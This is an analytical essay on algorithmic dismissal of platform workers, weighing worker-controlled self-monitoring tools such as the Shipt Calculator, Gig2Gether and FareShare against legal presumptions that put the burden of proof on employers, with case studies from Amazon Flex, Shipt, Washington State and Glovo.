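# Technical and legal remedies for algorithmic dismissal: self-monitoring tools and presumptions in favour of the worker

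## Dismissal by algorithm and the argument for legal presumptions

Algorithmic dismissal occurs when an automated system makes or substantially shapes the decision to end someone's work. It is part of algorithmic management, which *Regulating AI at Work* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) defines as collecting information to organise, monitor or evaluate work, or using such information to support or fully automate decisions about pay, hours, promotion, discipline and termination. Algorithmic management started on work platforms, the companies that hand out rides, deliveries or small online tasks through an app, and has since spread to shops, warehouses and healthcare. Platforms often treat their workers as self-employed, and Veena Dubal argues in *Data Laws at Work* (2025) that this put these companies in a unique position to experiment with automated control. Platforms usually call dismissal "deactivation",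 which means suspending or removing a worker's access to the app that provides their work.

Workers dismissed by an algorithm often cannot find out why. One remedy is to give them self-monitoring tools, software that they or their organisations control and use to record or analyse the workers' hours, trips, pay or treatment. Another is to change the law so that the employer has to prove its case, rather than the worker having to disprove it.

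### The dismissal of Stephen Normandin

Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) describes how Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old Army veteran in Phoenix, lost his work with Amazon Flex, a programme in which independent contractors deliver packages in their own cars. He had been delivering for almost four years. Amazon's software tracked whether each driver reached the delivery station on time, finished the route within the set window and left the package where the customer had asked. It used this to rate each driver Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk. Normandin's ratings were so good that someone asked if he would like to train other drivers.

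His problems began in August 2020, when Amazon sent him to apartment complexes before dawn, while the gates were locked. His instructions were to leave packages at the main office, which was also closed. He phoned the customer, then driver support, but neither call got him in. Around the same time, he could not open an Amazon locker, spent 30 minutes on the phone with support and returned the packages to the station as instructed. His rating fell sharply. He called again to explain about the locker, was told Amazon would fix the problem, and waited six weeks for his rating to recover.

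On 2 October he got up at 3 a.m. to look for a route and could not log on. In a generic email, Amazon told him that his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level" and that it was terminating him. Bajgiran, a Harvard law student writing on the labour law blog OnLabor, quotes his response: "Just what standards have I not met?"

Amazon gave Normandin the usual ten days to appeal. He wrote back at once to explain the circumstances, and Amazon promised to look into the matter. When he sent more information, he received an identical reply under a different name. On 19 October he wrote again, copying in Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, and asked for "specific details on how this decision for deactivation of my account was reached". Amazon sent its final refusal on 28 October. It acknowledged that drivers have difficult days and said it had already taken this into account, but did not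 answer his particular claims. His only remaining option was arbitration (a private hearing in place of a court), which costs a driver $200. Few drivers pay it. Normandin used his pandemic stimulus money to start a small-engine repair business.

Amazon disputes that machines fire its drivers. Its spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the drivers' complaints were anecdotal and that the company investigates every appeal. According to The Batch's *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, Amazon also said that human managers review the drivers whom the system flags and that an algorithm does not make the final decision to terminate. But people familiar with the programme told Bloomberg that machines most likely wrote the first few replies to an appeal, and that managers who did get involved usually gave the case a hasty look because they had performance targets of their own. Those sources are mostly unnamed,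 and Bloomberg interviewed only 15 drivers, four of whom said that Amazon had wrongly terminated them, which is too few to show how often the system errs. The definition of algorithmic dismissal covers both accounts, since it includes decisions that software substantially shaped, such as when a manager confirms a rating after a glance.

Amazon's *Colorado’s Protections for Delivery Network Company Drivers Act (PDNCD)* explains that state law now gives deactivated Flex drivers in Colorado a right to written reasons and 30 days to appeal, and that Amazon answers within 14 days. Elsewhere in the United States, the core of the system appears unchanged. *Delivering Precarity* (Pinto, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, lists the five measures that determine a driver's standing: arriving within five minutes of the start time, cancelling at least 45 minutes ahead, the share of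 items delivered, delivery by the deadline, and receipt by the customer. Drivers do not know how Amazon weights these measures, or at what point an "At Risk" driver loses access.

The problem extends beyond Amazon. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) describes how Uber deactivated Gregory Hardin's account two weeks after he bought a new phone. Hardin says Uber had flagged the account for a login on another device. According to city data, rideshare platforms in Chicago reinstated fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 drivers they had removed. That figure alone does not prove unfairness. It would also be low if nearly all the removals were justified or if few drivers appealed, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

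### Secrecy, complexity and missing records

Opacity is the worker's inability to learn what data, rules or error rates lay behind a decision. It can have three different causes, which require different remedies.

In the simplest case, the company knows the reason for a dismissal and keeps it secret. In India, *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) describes gig workers' apps that announce a deactivation in a one-line "policy violation" banner, with no evidence and no clear deadline for an appeal. Companies defend this secrecy as a security measure. Irani (2026), in *Algorithms of Suspicion*, studied account suspensions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small data-processing tasks, and found that its engineers divide the world into customers and "bad actors" who will game any rule they can see. Legislators have sometimes accepted the security argument. A California statute that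 requires online marketplaces to give written grounds for suspensions exempts information that would hinder fraud prevention. Irani replies that a secure system should withstand an adversary who knows how it works. That may not hold for a crude rule with a fixed threshold, because a cheat who knew the threshold could stay just under it. But the risk of cheating is a much weaker reason for refusing to tell one dismissed person what evidence counted against them.

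Technical complexity is a separate problem, because the employer could not explain the decision even if it wanted to. Philippa Collins, on the UK Labour Law Blog (2021), points out that an employer may not have designed the algorithm it uses, and that some systems adjust themselves over time in ways a judge could not easily follow. Adams-Prassl likewise warns that managers may not understand the capabilities and failures of the technology they buy. Amazon, for example, sells its fraud detection methods to other companies, and Irani reports that the software may mark people as risky when their phone number and internet address belong to different countries, or because they do not resemble the legitimate customers in its data. An honest explanation for a suspension on these grounds would be that the person's pattern was unusual, which is not misconduct.

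The relevant facts may also never have been recorded. Flex software could register that a package had not arrived, but as Bloomberg notes, it could not detect what had stopped the driver, and the customer could not see it either. Normandin phoned support about the locked gate, so Amazon may have had a note of it, but nothing he received told him whether the note affected his rating. Irani gives a clearer example from Mechanical Turk. Amazon suspended a mother and son who logged in from the same internet address because its system, which had no record of who lived in the house, took them for one person with two accounts.

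Records about the system itself can also be incomplete. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping about algorithms, suggests that documenting a monitoring system could help employees investigate the changing metrics and thresholds behind a warning, such as how many times they must badge into the office over a set period. If no one recorded which threshold applied in a given week, a later order to disclose it will produce nothing.

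A disclosure order can overcome secrecy, but it does little when a system is so complex that the documents don't explain its decisions, and it cannot recover a missing record. The only remedies for a missing record are another record that someone else made at the time, or a legal rule that decides which party loses because the record is missing.

### The argument in premises

The argument for legal presumptions joins positions that several writers hold separately. As a whole it belongs to none of them. It runs:

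1. The employer holds the evidence about why it ended the work.
2. A worker's own records can show what the worker did, but cannot show why the system acted.
3. Making workers document themselves in order to keep their work treats them as suspects.
4. So the law should presume the worker's innocence, privacy and dignity, and make the employer prove otherwise.

The first premise has the most support. Colclough, in *Protecting Workers’ Rights in Digitalised Workplaces*, starts from the fact that workers lack information employers and developers have, including the systems' instructions and training data. Adams-Prassl and Pinto make a similar point, and Privacy International (2026), a campaigning charity, argues that companies gain unfair control by withholding information. The premise needs qualifying because an employer that rents its software may not hold all the evidence, though it is still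 far better placed than the worker to demand it from the vendor.

The best support for the second premise is an observation by Irani. Amazon gives some Mechanical Turk workers a "Masters" status, which opens a large stream of extra work, but does not publish the criteria. Workers compared their statistics on forums to work out the rule, but the figures they could see, tasks completed and the percentage approved, did not seem to predict who got the status. Formal requests have also fallen short. Privacy International's *Managed by Bots* recounts how Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit in London, filed more than 500 requests for drivers' and couriers' data with seven companies and still could not learn how algorithms calculated a score used to prioritise the dispatch of trips. A worker's own records can still be useful. A timestamped photograph of a locked gate could show that the rating was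 undeserved, even though it would not explain the rating, and that may be enough for someone who wants the job back.

On the third premise, Privacy International comes closest to the language of suspicion. It argues that employers using these algorithms seem to leave workers to prove their innocence, when management should have to prove their guilt. Irani objects to the labour involved, and says workers should be able to see and correct their data but should not have the extra, unpaid job of keeping it correct. The third premise is the most contestable, because many people keep a diary of their hours without feeling accused, and a tool offered by a union is not an order from a manager. It holds where workers lose their case for lack of such records, because self-monitoring is then no longer a choice.

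The conclusion depends on two ideas from the law of evidence. The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the evidence leaves the question undecided. The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be to count as proved, usually more likely than not in civil cases.

A presumption of innocence at work would treat alleged misconduct or poor performance as unproven until the employer proves it. Colclough asks for a broader reversal of the burden of proof, under which employers must prove that their systems cause no harm or violation. Gaudio (2021), in *Algorithmic Bosses Can't Lie!*, counts presumptions in the employee's favour among the techniques that European legal systems already have. British law provides some of this protection. Collins notes that an employer must show the tribunal its reason for a dismissal, and argues that the employer must also "look behind" the data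 for bias or for causes outside the worker's control. The protection covers only employees, so it excludes many of the people whom platforms deactivate.

Under a presumption of privacy, monitoring a worker would be unlawful unless the employer justified it. Adams-Prassl proposes a rule of this kind without using the name. A management system would be lawful only if it were proportionate and also either strictly necessary for the employment contract, necessary to meet a legal duty, or necessary to protect someone's vital interests. The worker's consent would not count as a justification.

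A presumption of dignity would entitle a worker to reasons, a hearing and a responsible human decision-maker unless the employer could justify withholding them. Privacy International bases its call for clear reasons and human review on workers' right to privacy and dignity. Adams-Prassl goes further than a presumption, which an employer could rebut, and proposes prohibiting automated termination in all circumstances.

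The first two premises are not enough to support the conclusion. If the problem is that the employer holds the evidence, the obvious remedy is to require disclosure, which is the purpose of rights to obtain one's personal data or an explanation of a decision. The case for going further rests on two problems that disclosure does not solve, complexity and missing records, and on the employer's incentives. Former Amazon managers told Bloomberg that the company found it cheaper to trust the algorithms than to pay people to investigate mistaken firings, so long as it could easily replace the drivers. A platform with many applicants loses little when it wrongly suspends a worker. If it had to prove its case or reinstate the worker, it would have a reason to keep better records and to check them before acting.

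### The case for tools

Those who put tools first can accept nearly all of this and still object that legislatures are slow and that a presumption helps no one until it is enacted and enforced. A bill that Senator Chris Coons introduced in December 2020, to let people reverse mistaken algorithmic decisions, had made no progress by the time Bloomberg reported on Normandin the following June. Walk-Morris reports that the Illinois law the governor signed in August 2026 only makes an appeals process for drivers possible. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, protects people who work for platforms but, as Adams-Prassl complains, leaves out everyone else. In the meantime, drivers who lose their accounts can use software that already exists.

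Self-monitoring tools can help workers before anyone loses an account, for instance in bargaining over pay, whereas a presumption helps only once there is a dispute. *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability* (2024) describes researchers and advocates who, lacking adequate regulation, turn to shared worker data to restore workers' power, hold platforms to account and press for the missing rules. Organisation also matters. Turkopticon, a group run by Mechanical Turk workers, took the case of the mother and son to an Amazon manager and got the accounts restored without the help of any statute. But Irani writes that Amazon gave the mother only a $10 gift card for two weeks of lost earnings.

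Missing records are a harder problem for defenders of presumptions. If nobody notes that the gate was locked, a presumption can decide who wins, but it cannot establish what happened. The platform will sometimes be right about the driver, and Uber stressed in its response to Privacy International that its technology is there to keep riders and drivers safe. A rule that settles every doubt in the worker's favour will occasionally return a dangerous driver to the road. Evidence recorded at the time leaves fewer cases in doubt, and often only the worker is there to record it.

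In practice, the two remedies already depend on each other. *FareShare* (2025) presents a tool that labour organisers use to estimate the wages a driver lost through deactivation. The tool was worth building because the drivers work in one of the few places where the law protects them against unfair deactivation, so the estimate can be used in an appeal.

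## Gathering evidence with tools that workers control

A dismissed worker can gather a good deal of evidence without the employer's help. Most of it is on the worker's phone: screenshots of trips, ratings and warnings, the app's pay history, messages with support, and a location log if the worker has kept one. Some drivers also have dashcam footage. Footage can rebut a passenger's complaint of dangerous driving, and a location log can show that a courier reached the address. A pay history shows how much money the worker lost, but has no bearing on why the work ended.

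Workers in the United States have a particular reason to keep such records. Tech Monitor reported in 2021 that, unlike Europeans, they had little legal power to demand their data from a platform, and that activists were building their own software instead. One example was UberCheats, a browser extension that an Uber Eats driver wrote to spot discrepancies in pay.

### From screenshots to usable records

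The worker has to save the records first, because access to them can end with the job. Staff at the Washington State drivers' union that uses *FareShare* told the tool's designers that some drivers arrive locked out of the app, so nobody can see the earnings their claim depends on. A worker who has received a warning but can still log in should copy everything immediately, including the messages. Some drivers can download their earnings statements as PDFs from a computer, which is quicker than photographing a screen. Screenshots need to show the full date, because when the union's staff scrolled back through months of earnings, they could lose track of whether they were looking at August of this year or last.

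The next step, extraction, turns the pictures into a table with one row for each trip or order. People can type in the figures or use optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts an image of text into text. Both methods produce errors, so someone has to check the table against the originals and any weekly total that the app shows. Keeping the original images afterwards is useful because the platform may dispute the table.

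One worker's table may be enough for a claim about that worker's pay. To find out whether a platform has changed its rules, workers have to pool their records, preferably without names and exact locations. They also need a suitable baseline to compare the pooled figures with, and finding one can be harder than writing the software.

### Detecting a hidden pay cut

Shipt is a grocery delivery company that Target owns. Until early 2020 it paid its workers $5 for each order plus 7.5% of the order's value. It then began moving them to a new formula, which workers called V2. Shipt said V2 would be fairer because it accounted for things like mileage and shopping time, but it did not publish the formula, so workers could not check this claim.

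Workers who suspected a pay cut sent screenshots of their pay histories to organisers, who typed each order into a spreadsheet. This took many hours, and the organisers had no time to tell individual workers what their own figures showed. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the tool that replaced this manual work, the Shipt Calculator, which MIT researchers developed with the organisers and the non-profit worker organisation Coworker.org. The organisers wanted a text-message chatbot because many platform workers do not own a desktop computer. A worker texted in screenshots, OCR software extracted the orders, and the chatbot confirmed that it had them. Texting "PAY" then showed the worker how many of the orders fell under V2 and what the old formula would have paid. Texting "METRO" gave a comparison with other workers in the same area, but only if at least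 ten of them had signed up.

The analysis was possible because the old formula was public: $5 plus 7.5% of the order's value. For every order, the researchers calculated what Shipt would have paid under this formula and compared it with the actual payment. If the two differed, they classed the order as V2. One order in their data was worth $170.03 and paid $17.75, which matches the old formula. Another was worth $187.55 and paid $14.00. The old formula would have given $19.07, so they classed the order as V2, and the worker lost $5.07.

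This method compares each payment with what the same order would have earned before, so the result does not depend on whether V2 workers happened to get larger or smaller orders. But the OCR software sometimes dropped a digit and turned a $16 payment into $6, which would look like a V2 order with a large pay cut. To limit such errors, Calacci and Pentland kept only orders whose base pay and tip added up to the total. They also excluded orders that paid more than $55 before tips or were worth more than $500, and workers who had sent in fewer than ten orders. That left 5,271 of 5,684 orders, and 140 of 201 workers. The 7% of orders they dropped include some that the software may have read correctly, so that figure is not the OCR's error rate.

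On average, V2 paid workers $0.57 more per order than the old formula would have. Yet about 41% of the workers earned less, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people lost out week after week, which suggests that V2 was worse for certain workers rather than erratic. The researchers could not tell what these workers had in common, because apart from pay they had collected only the workers' locations, and they found no pattern there.

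Shipt had said that under V2 average base pay would "remain consistent overall, and slightly higher in some markets". The workers' data did not contradict this, because average pay can rise even when two in five workers lose money. The losses were visible only in individual pay records. Coworker.org published early results in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020), as workers announced a three-day boycott to demand a return to transparent pay. The share of workers who lost pay was also 41% in that release, which used a slightly different dataset of 6,503 data points from 213 workers.

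The figure is good evidence about the workers who took part but a poor estimate for Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000. Organisers recruited people through online forums and word of mouth, and workers with a grievance were probably more likely to respond.

A dismissed worker can rarely use the same method, because platforms seldom publish an exact rule for deactivation, whereas Shipt's old formula gave the researchers a known baseline. Pooled records might show, for example, that many drivers lost their accounts in the week after an app update. That would be a good reason to question the update but would not prove that any one decision was wrong.

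### Sharing records across platforms

The Shipt Calculator served one campaign at one company and covered only pay. In *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 11 American policy experts and 14 gig workers what a broader tool should collect. Both groups wanted data on pay and unpaid working time, and more attention to safety and discrimination. The tool that followed also accepts written accounts, because earnings figures show little about threatening passengers or dangerous dogs.

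*Gig2Gether* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web app of the same name for workers on different platforms. Workers can log income and expenses, track their earnings over time, and post "stories" about problems or about strategies that worked. They choose whether other workers, policymakers or advocates may see each story they post. Uber drivers can upload a file of their past trips, while pet sitters and freelancers type in each job.

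The researchers recruited nine Uber drivers, five pet sitters on Rover and two freelancers on Upwork. One driver dropped out after the introductory session because he feared taking part would break Uber's policies, and another left for personal reasons. The other 14 used the app for seven days. They made 120 income entries, 41 of them by one person, and 20 expense entries. They also wrote 27 stories and shared 22 of them with all three audiences. The most common tag was safety.

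These numbers show that workers will contribute for a week when they are paid. Participants received up to $200, including $15 for each day they uploaded something. The study could not show what pooled data would reveal, because the collective statistics page did not yet contain real data.

It also left open how a larger version would keep out false entries. The researchers verified participants by asking them to show their work profiles on a video call, which would be impractical with thousands of users. They thought the trip files that Uber gives drivers on request were more reliable, because these are hard to fabricate. They did not insist on them, however, because they feared this could get drivers deactivated.

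Two of the drivers suggested features that would be useful in a dispute. One proposed attaching the trip record to the story about it, so that readers could see the trip was real. Another wanted the app to mark edited posts. Anyone judging a dismissal would likewise want to know whether an independent record supports the worker's account and whether the worker changed it later. But Hsieh and colleagues were testing a prototype. Their study produced lessons for designers, and nobody had yet used the data to contest a decision.

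### Lost wages in Washington State

FareShare has a narrower purpose and a more demanding audience, since its reports go to companies and arbitrators. The legal protections behind those reports began in 2020, when Seattle passed the first American ordinance against unwarranted deactivation of rideshare drivers. Before it took effect in July 2021, according to *FareShare*, drivers had to prove their innocence, and companies had no duty to investigate fairly. A state law, House Bill 2076, then extended protection to all of Washington. Since January 2023, appeals have followed agreements between the platforms and a driver resolution centre run by the state's largest rideshare union.

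A platform that deactivates a driver must notify the driver and pass on the union's contact details. The union interviews the driver, asks the company for its reasons and tries to negotiate. If negotiation fails, the case can go to a panel that includes a neutral third party. The panel applies a "just cause standard", which requires a good enough reason for the deactivation, and can order the company to pay the driver for the time lost.

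Between July 2021 and December 2023, 80% of the drivers who qualified for representation had their deactivations overturned. More than 1,400 drivers have regained their accounts through the union's appeals, and drivers have recovered about $3.5 million. The 80% figure leaves out drivers who never appealed or did not qualify, so it does not measure the share of all deactivations that are wrong. Nor is it comparable with Chicago's reinstatement rate of under 4%, which covers every driver the platforms removed.

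To claim lost pay, the union has to show what the driver used to earn. Its representatives photographed the weekly earnings on the driver's phone, which took 20 to 25 minutes. The legal team then spent two to three hours typing the figures into a spreadsheet and calculating interest. If a week was missing, the driver had to come back for another appointment.

With FareShare, the driver logs in to an Uber or Lyft account through a sign-up page, and a commercial data service called Argyle copies the trip history. This takes two to 24 hours. A lawyer then enters the dates of the deactivation and any reinstatement, and the tool produces a report.

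The designers tested it with the union for three months from the end of December 2024. In that time, 122 users signed up and linked 178 accounts, of which 35 (20%) failed to sync. Most of the failures involved Uber accounts and came from errors at Argyle, but some drivers had missed the button that shared their data with the union.

When the tool worked, sign-up took two to three minutes and producing a report took about two. These times are rough because they come largely from a one-day visit to the union's office, where the researchers watched seven representatives and two lawyers. *FareShare* also reports that the tool eliminated copying errors. This is plausible, since nobody has to copy anything, but the designers did not publish error rates that would allow a comparison with the old method. The representatives kept taking screenshots at the lawyers' request, which was sensible because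 one account in five failed to sync.

The lawyers also used the coordinates in a driver's data to confirm a trip in Vancouver, Washington, that one company had left out of its records. They used the earnings figures to open negotiations. One lawyer said that Lyft typically would not respond until the union had supplied those figures.

### Calculating a claim

The union divides the driver's earnings in the 12 weeks before the deactivation by 84 to get a daily average, then multiplies this by the number of days the platform blocked the account. It then adds interest, which FareShare sets at 12% by default. The 12-week period comes from Seattle's rules. The state law refers only to an "agreed-upon formula".

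Suppose a driver earned $980 a week for eight weeks and then $560 a week for four. That is $10,080 over 84 days, or $120 a day. If the platform blocks the account for 60 days, the claim is $7,200. Simple interest at 12% a year on the full $7,200 for those 60 days would add about $142.

A different reference period would change the result considerably. Suppose the same driver had averaged $1,022 a week over the 40 weeks before that:

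| Reference period | Earnings | Days | Daily average | Claim for 60 days, before interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 weeks | $2,240 | 28 | $80 | $4,800 |
| Last 12 weeks | $10,080 | 84 | $120 | $7,200 |
| Last 52 weeks | $50,960 | 364 | $140 | $8,400 |

The platform would prefer to calculate lost earnings from the last month, while the driver would prefer to use the last year. The recent weeks are the better guide to what the deactivation cost if the driver had decided to work less, but they are misleading if the car was in the repair shop. A rule that fixes the period in advance avoids this argument, but it will be somewhat wrong for drivers whose earnings vary.

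If one of the $980 weeks fails to sync and the lawyer still divides by 84, the claim falls by $700. Averaging over only the days worked and then multiplying by calendar days overstates the loss. A driver who earned the same $10,080 by working five days a week made $168 per working day, and multiplying that by 60 calendar days gives $10,080, which is $2,880 too much. The union's formula avoids this error by using calendar days throughout. However, it does not deduct the fuel the driver saved or money earned on a rival app in the meantime, so a platform might reasonably say that it is generous.

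Seattle's rules also set a flat rate of $200 a day, rising with inflation, if the platform neither supplied the driver's earnings nor accepted the figures offered on the driver's behalf. For the driver in the example, 60 days at this rate come to $12,000, so the platform would save money by producing its records. But if a driver usually makes $300 a day, the platform has an incentive to withhold its records, because the flat rate is less than the driver's actual earnings.

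FareShare's designers took the calculation from the wording of Seattle's rules. A driver in a state without such rules could produce an equally accurate report but would have no panel to send it to. Even in Washington, the report only establishes how much the driver should get if the deactivation was unjustified, and the panel has to decide separately whether it was.

### The investigation of Glovo's app

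The strongest evidence that technical analysis on the workers' side can lead an authority to act comes from Italy, where a subsidiary, Foodinho, operates the delivery app Glovo. Reversing.Works, a group that specialises in analysing digital platforms, began examining the app in 2021 under its earlier name, Tracking Exposed. Its *Reverse engineering per le masse* traces the project to a rider whose Glovo account disappeared. Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders* lists a grant of €44,500 for the case.

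According to AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*, researchers posed as a courier and ran the Glovo app on a special version of Android that let them see its background activity. They also analysed the data it sent over the network. They found that the app recorded riders' locations outside working hours and passed them to Google and to unauthorised trackers, along with information that identified the riders.

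Italy's data protection authority had meanwhile opened an investigation for another reason. In its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali recounts that Sebastian Galassi, a rider, died after a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022, and that newspapers then reported that Foodinho had disconnected his account. The company told the authority that an employee had disabled the account by hand to stop anyone else from using it, and that the system had then sent an automatic deactivation message by mistake. Inspectors visited the company in December 2022 and again in February and March 2023. They returned in July 2023 after receiving a report about how the riders' app handled personal data.

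In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, explains that until August 2023 the app tracked riders even when they had closed it. Eurofound adds that the company broke a 1970 labour law that requires employers to get a union's agreement or official authorisation before monitoring workers remotely.

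It is harder to say how much of this was due to the researchers. In EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, Reversing.Works says it played a crucial role in uncovering the background tracking and the sharing of data with undisclosed third parties, and that the authority confirmed its findings. The group has an interest in saying so, but the inspection of July 2023 fits its account, and ID Tech also reports that findings from IT experts helped prompt the investigation. The group does not claim credit for the part of the decision on dismissals.

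For that part, the authority needed its own powers, because the researchers could observe what the app did on a phone, but counting closed accounts required access to the company's system. The authority's inspectors had Foodinho's staff open the system in front of them, and learned that Foodinho had deactivated 6,369 riders' accounts in 2022 and blocked 53,861. Foodinho also told them that a person reviewed the documents a blocked rider sent in, but that the blocking notice went out automatically.

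## What self-monitoring cannot prove and what it costs

The score, the threshold and any customer complaint are in the company's records, so a dismissed worker cannot get them from even a careful log. The researchers who examined Glovo's app faced the same limit.

### A complete log that proves too little

Suppose a platform deactivates a driver for account sharing, which means letting someone else work under the driver's name. The driver has a log that recorded the phone's location every minute for the past month, without gaps, and it matches the start and end of every trip. The log cannot refute the accusation because it doesn't show who was holding the phone, and it would look the same if the driver had lent the phone to a cousin.

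Even if the driver could prove that the phone never left their pocket, the log would leave all of this open:

- whether someone else logged in to the account from a second device;
- what triggered the accusation, such as a failed face check or a passenger who said the driver did not match the photo;
- what score the system gave the driver, and what score leads to deactivation;
- which other drivers the system used for comparison, if it looks for unusual behaviour;
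- how often the check is wrong;
- whether a person reviewed the case, and what that person saw.

The log could even help the platform. If the platform recorded a trip across town while the log shows the driver's phone was at home, the log is good evidence that somebody else was using the account. The driver would then have to argue that the other person had stolen the login.

Platforms use data that workers cannot see. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026), Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues interviewed managers at food and grocery delivery platforms. One manager described checking whether a courier's phone was on Wi-Fi or a mobile network, and its signal strength, to work out whether the courier had been at the restaurant. Two managers mentioned fraud or risk scores for couriers, customers and restaurants. The managers also knew that some couriers fake their GPS position, which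 gives them a reason to doubt any location log from a courier's own phone.

Workers who track their ratings closely still have trouble working out the rules behind them. For *At the end of the day, I am accountable* (2024), Hernandez, Song and colleagues interviewed 25 American drivers and couriers who kept records of their own work. An Amazon Flex driver had one problem with a missing package and one with lateness, yet his rating stayed near the top of "Fantastic". He said other drivers had dropped to "Great" after a single problem, and he did not know why. Another courier accepted eleven orders in a row to raise his acceptance rate, but it did not move. A third stopped working for a month to see what would happen to his falling ratings. They kept falling, and he concluded that the company was manipulating the ratings.

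He may have been right, but an ordinary rolling average would explain both couriers' observations equally well. If an acceptance rate covers the last 100 offers, eleven new acceptances replace the eleven oldest offers, and the rate stays the same if the courier had accepted those too. A rating based on recent weeks can likewise fall during a month off, as good weeks drop out of the calculation.

Conventional employees have the same difficulty. Sum, Shi and Fox (2025), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, analysed 200 Reddit posts about surveillance at work and interviewed ten workers in six countries. An engineer in India who trained chatbots on the side learned from colleagues that he had to keep a productivity score of 85% or risk removal from the project. He did not know how the software calculated the score, so he could not have checked it even if he had timed every minute of his day.

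But a worker does not always need to explain a decision to show that it was wrong. Sum and colleagues interviewed a woman who had taught English online. Software reported that she had smiled for only 17 minutes of a 30-minute lesson, and it marked her down for poor eye contact when she turned to pick up a prop. A video of the lesson could show that she was reaching for the prop, and a fair manager would then disregard the mark, even if the teacher did not know how the software measured eye contact.

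But she could answer the criticism only because the software had shown her what it was. A courier can use a location log to directly answer a platform's claim that they never reached an address, but if the platform cites only a "policy violation", they cannot tell which of several thousand entries matters.

### Patterns in pooled records

Defenders of self-monitoring can reply that pooled logs may reveal a rule that no single log could. Suppose 400 drivers pool their records, and 50 of them have recently changed phones. The platform has deactivated 12 of those 50 (24%) and 28 of the other 350 (8%). A driver who lost an account soon after buying a new phone, as Gregory Hardin did, now has a reason to suspect that changing phones led to the deactivation.

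However, some of the 12 may have been sharing their accounts, and people who share accounts may log in from new phones more often. Drivers who blame a new phone may also be more eager to join the pool. The figures would justify asking the platform whether it treats a new phone as a sign of fraud, but only the platform's records could confirm that it does.

Pooled evidence can also change the law without settling individual cases. *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers* (De Los Santos, Do and colleagues, 2024) recounts that two Amazon workers organised colleagues to investigate how the company monitored them. Soon after they published their findings, Minnesota required large companies to be open about work quotas and speed metrics. The timing alone does not show that the investigation caused the law, but a single worker's diary could hardly achieve this kind of result.

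### Unpaid work and distrust

Hernandez and colleagues describe self-tracking as invisible labour, meaning necessary but unpaid work. Seventeen of their interviewees made deliveries, six drove passengers and two did both. The workers used spreadsheets, commercial tracking apps, and pen and paper. They had to choose and test the tools, copy in figures that the platforms displayed only by day or by trip, and keep the results. One called tracking "a necessary evil" and pointed out that people with ordinary jobs never have to think about it.

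A courier who works 250 shifts a year and spends five minutes on records after each one would spend about 21 hours a year on them, while the platform collects its own records automatically. If the platform never makes an accusation, nobody will look at most of what the courier wrote.

However, drivers would do much of this work even without the threat of dismissal. American drivers are usually self-employed and can deduct business mileage from their taxable income. One said he would not have made money without tracking it. Others used their records to compare platforms or decide when to stop for the day, and several found this empowering. The objection about labour is therefore weak for mileage and income, which drivers have to record anyway, but much stronger for notes and photographs kept only to answer a possible accusation.

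When the Flex driver could not deliver to an office that had closed because of COVID, he wrote it down so that he could check later whether it had counted against him. He said his notes covered "things that are abnormal that Amazon might come and yell at me about". This is good evidence that self-documentation can put workers in the position of suspects, since he was preparing a defence before anyone had accused him. But it is one driver's experience. Hernandez and colleagues recruited only people who already tracked their work, so they could not show how many workers keep such notes or how many find it too much trouble.

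De Los Santos and colleagues studied the opposite case, workers' suspicion of the people they work for. "Sousveillance" means the monitoring of powerful people or organisations by those under their control. The researchers interviewed 16 freelancers on Upwork, a marketplace for online work such as writing and data entry, about mock-ups of three tools. One recorded unpaid work, another collected reviews of clients, and the third gave reminders about health. None of the freelancers knew the word, but all had done something like it, mostly by looking clients up online.

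They liked being able to avoid scams but were less keen on the extra work, and one said they were "already busy enough". Six worried that a client would take monitoring as a sign of mistrust. The tool that recorded unpaid work upset some workers. One said "I'd get depressed seeing how much unpaid work I do", and another thought it could feel condescending, because well-paid jobs are hard to find anyway.

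These findings apply only partly to drivers. A freelancer may hope for years of work from one client and has a personal relationship to protect, while a courier who photographs a parcel for an app is unlikely to damage a relationship of that kind. The finding about discouragement may apply more closely, because a log that shows a driver earning less than the minimum wage is useful to a campaign but may dishearten the driver who has to look at it every week.

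Unions can take over part of the work, as the drivers' union does in Washington State. Commercial tracking apps offer nothing comparable. Hsieh and colleagues note that these apps help with tasks such as tax and finding busy areas, but don't give enough support to workers in trouble.

Informal groups can offer that support. *Accounts of Gig Work on Interconnected Platforms*, a collection of papers from the University of Sydney, describes workers using Facebook groups to interpret platform failures and develop ways of coping. It finds that the groups help but leave workers to repair what the platform got wrong. A union with paid staff avoids more of this problem, but its lawyers still need workers to collect evidence such as photographs.

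### Records that help the other side

A detailed log can hurt the worker who kept it. In American and English civil courts, each side can generally obtain relevant documents from the other, including documents that hurt the holder's case. Arbitrators may allow less disclosure, but a worker who relies on one day of a location log should still expect the company to ask for other days.

Anyone with a minute-by-minute log can calculate the courier's speed. A courier who covered 6 kilometres in 4 minutes averaged 90 kilometres an hour. If the limit was 50, the log might prove both that the delivery was on time and that the courier was speeding, giving the platform a better reason for the deactivation than its original one.

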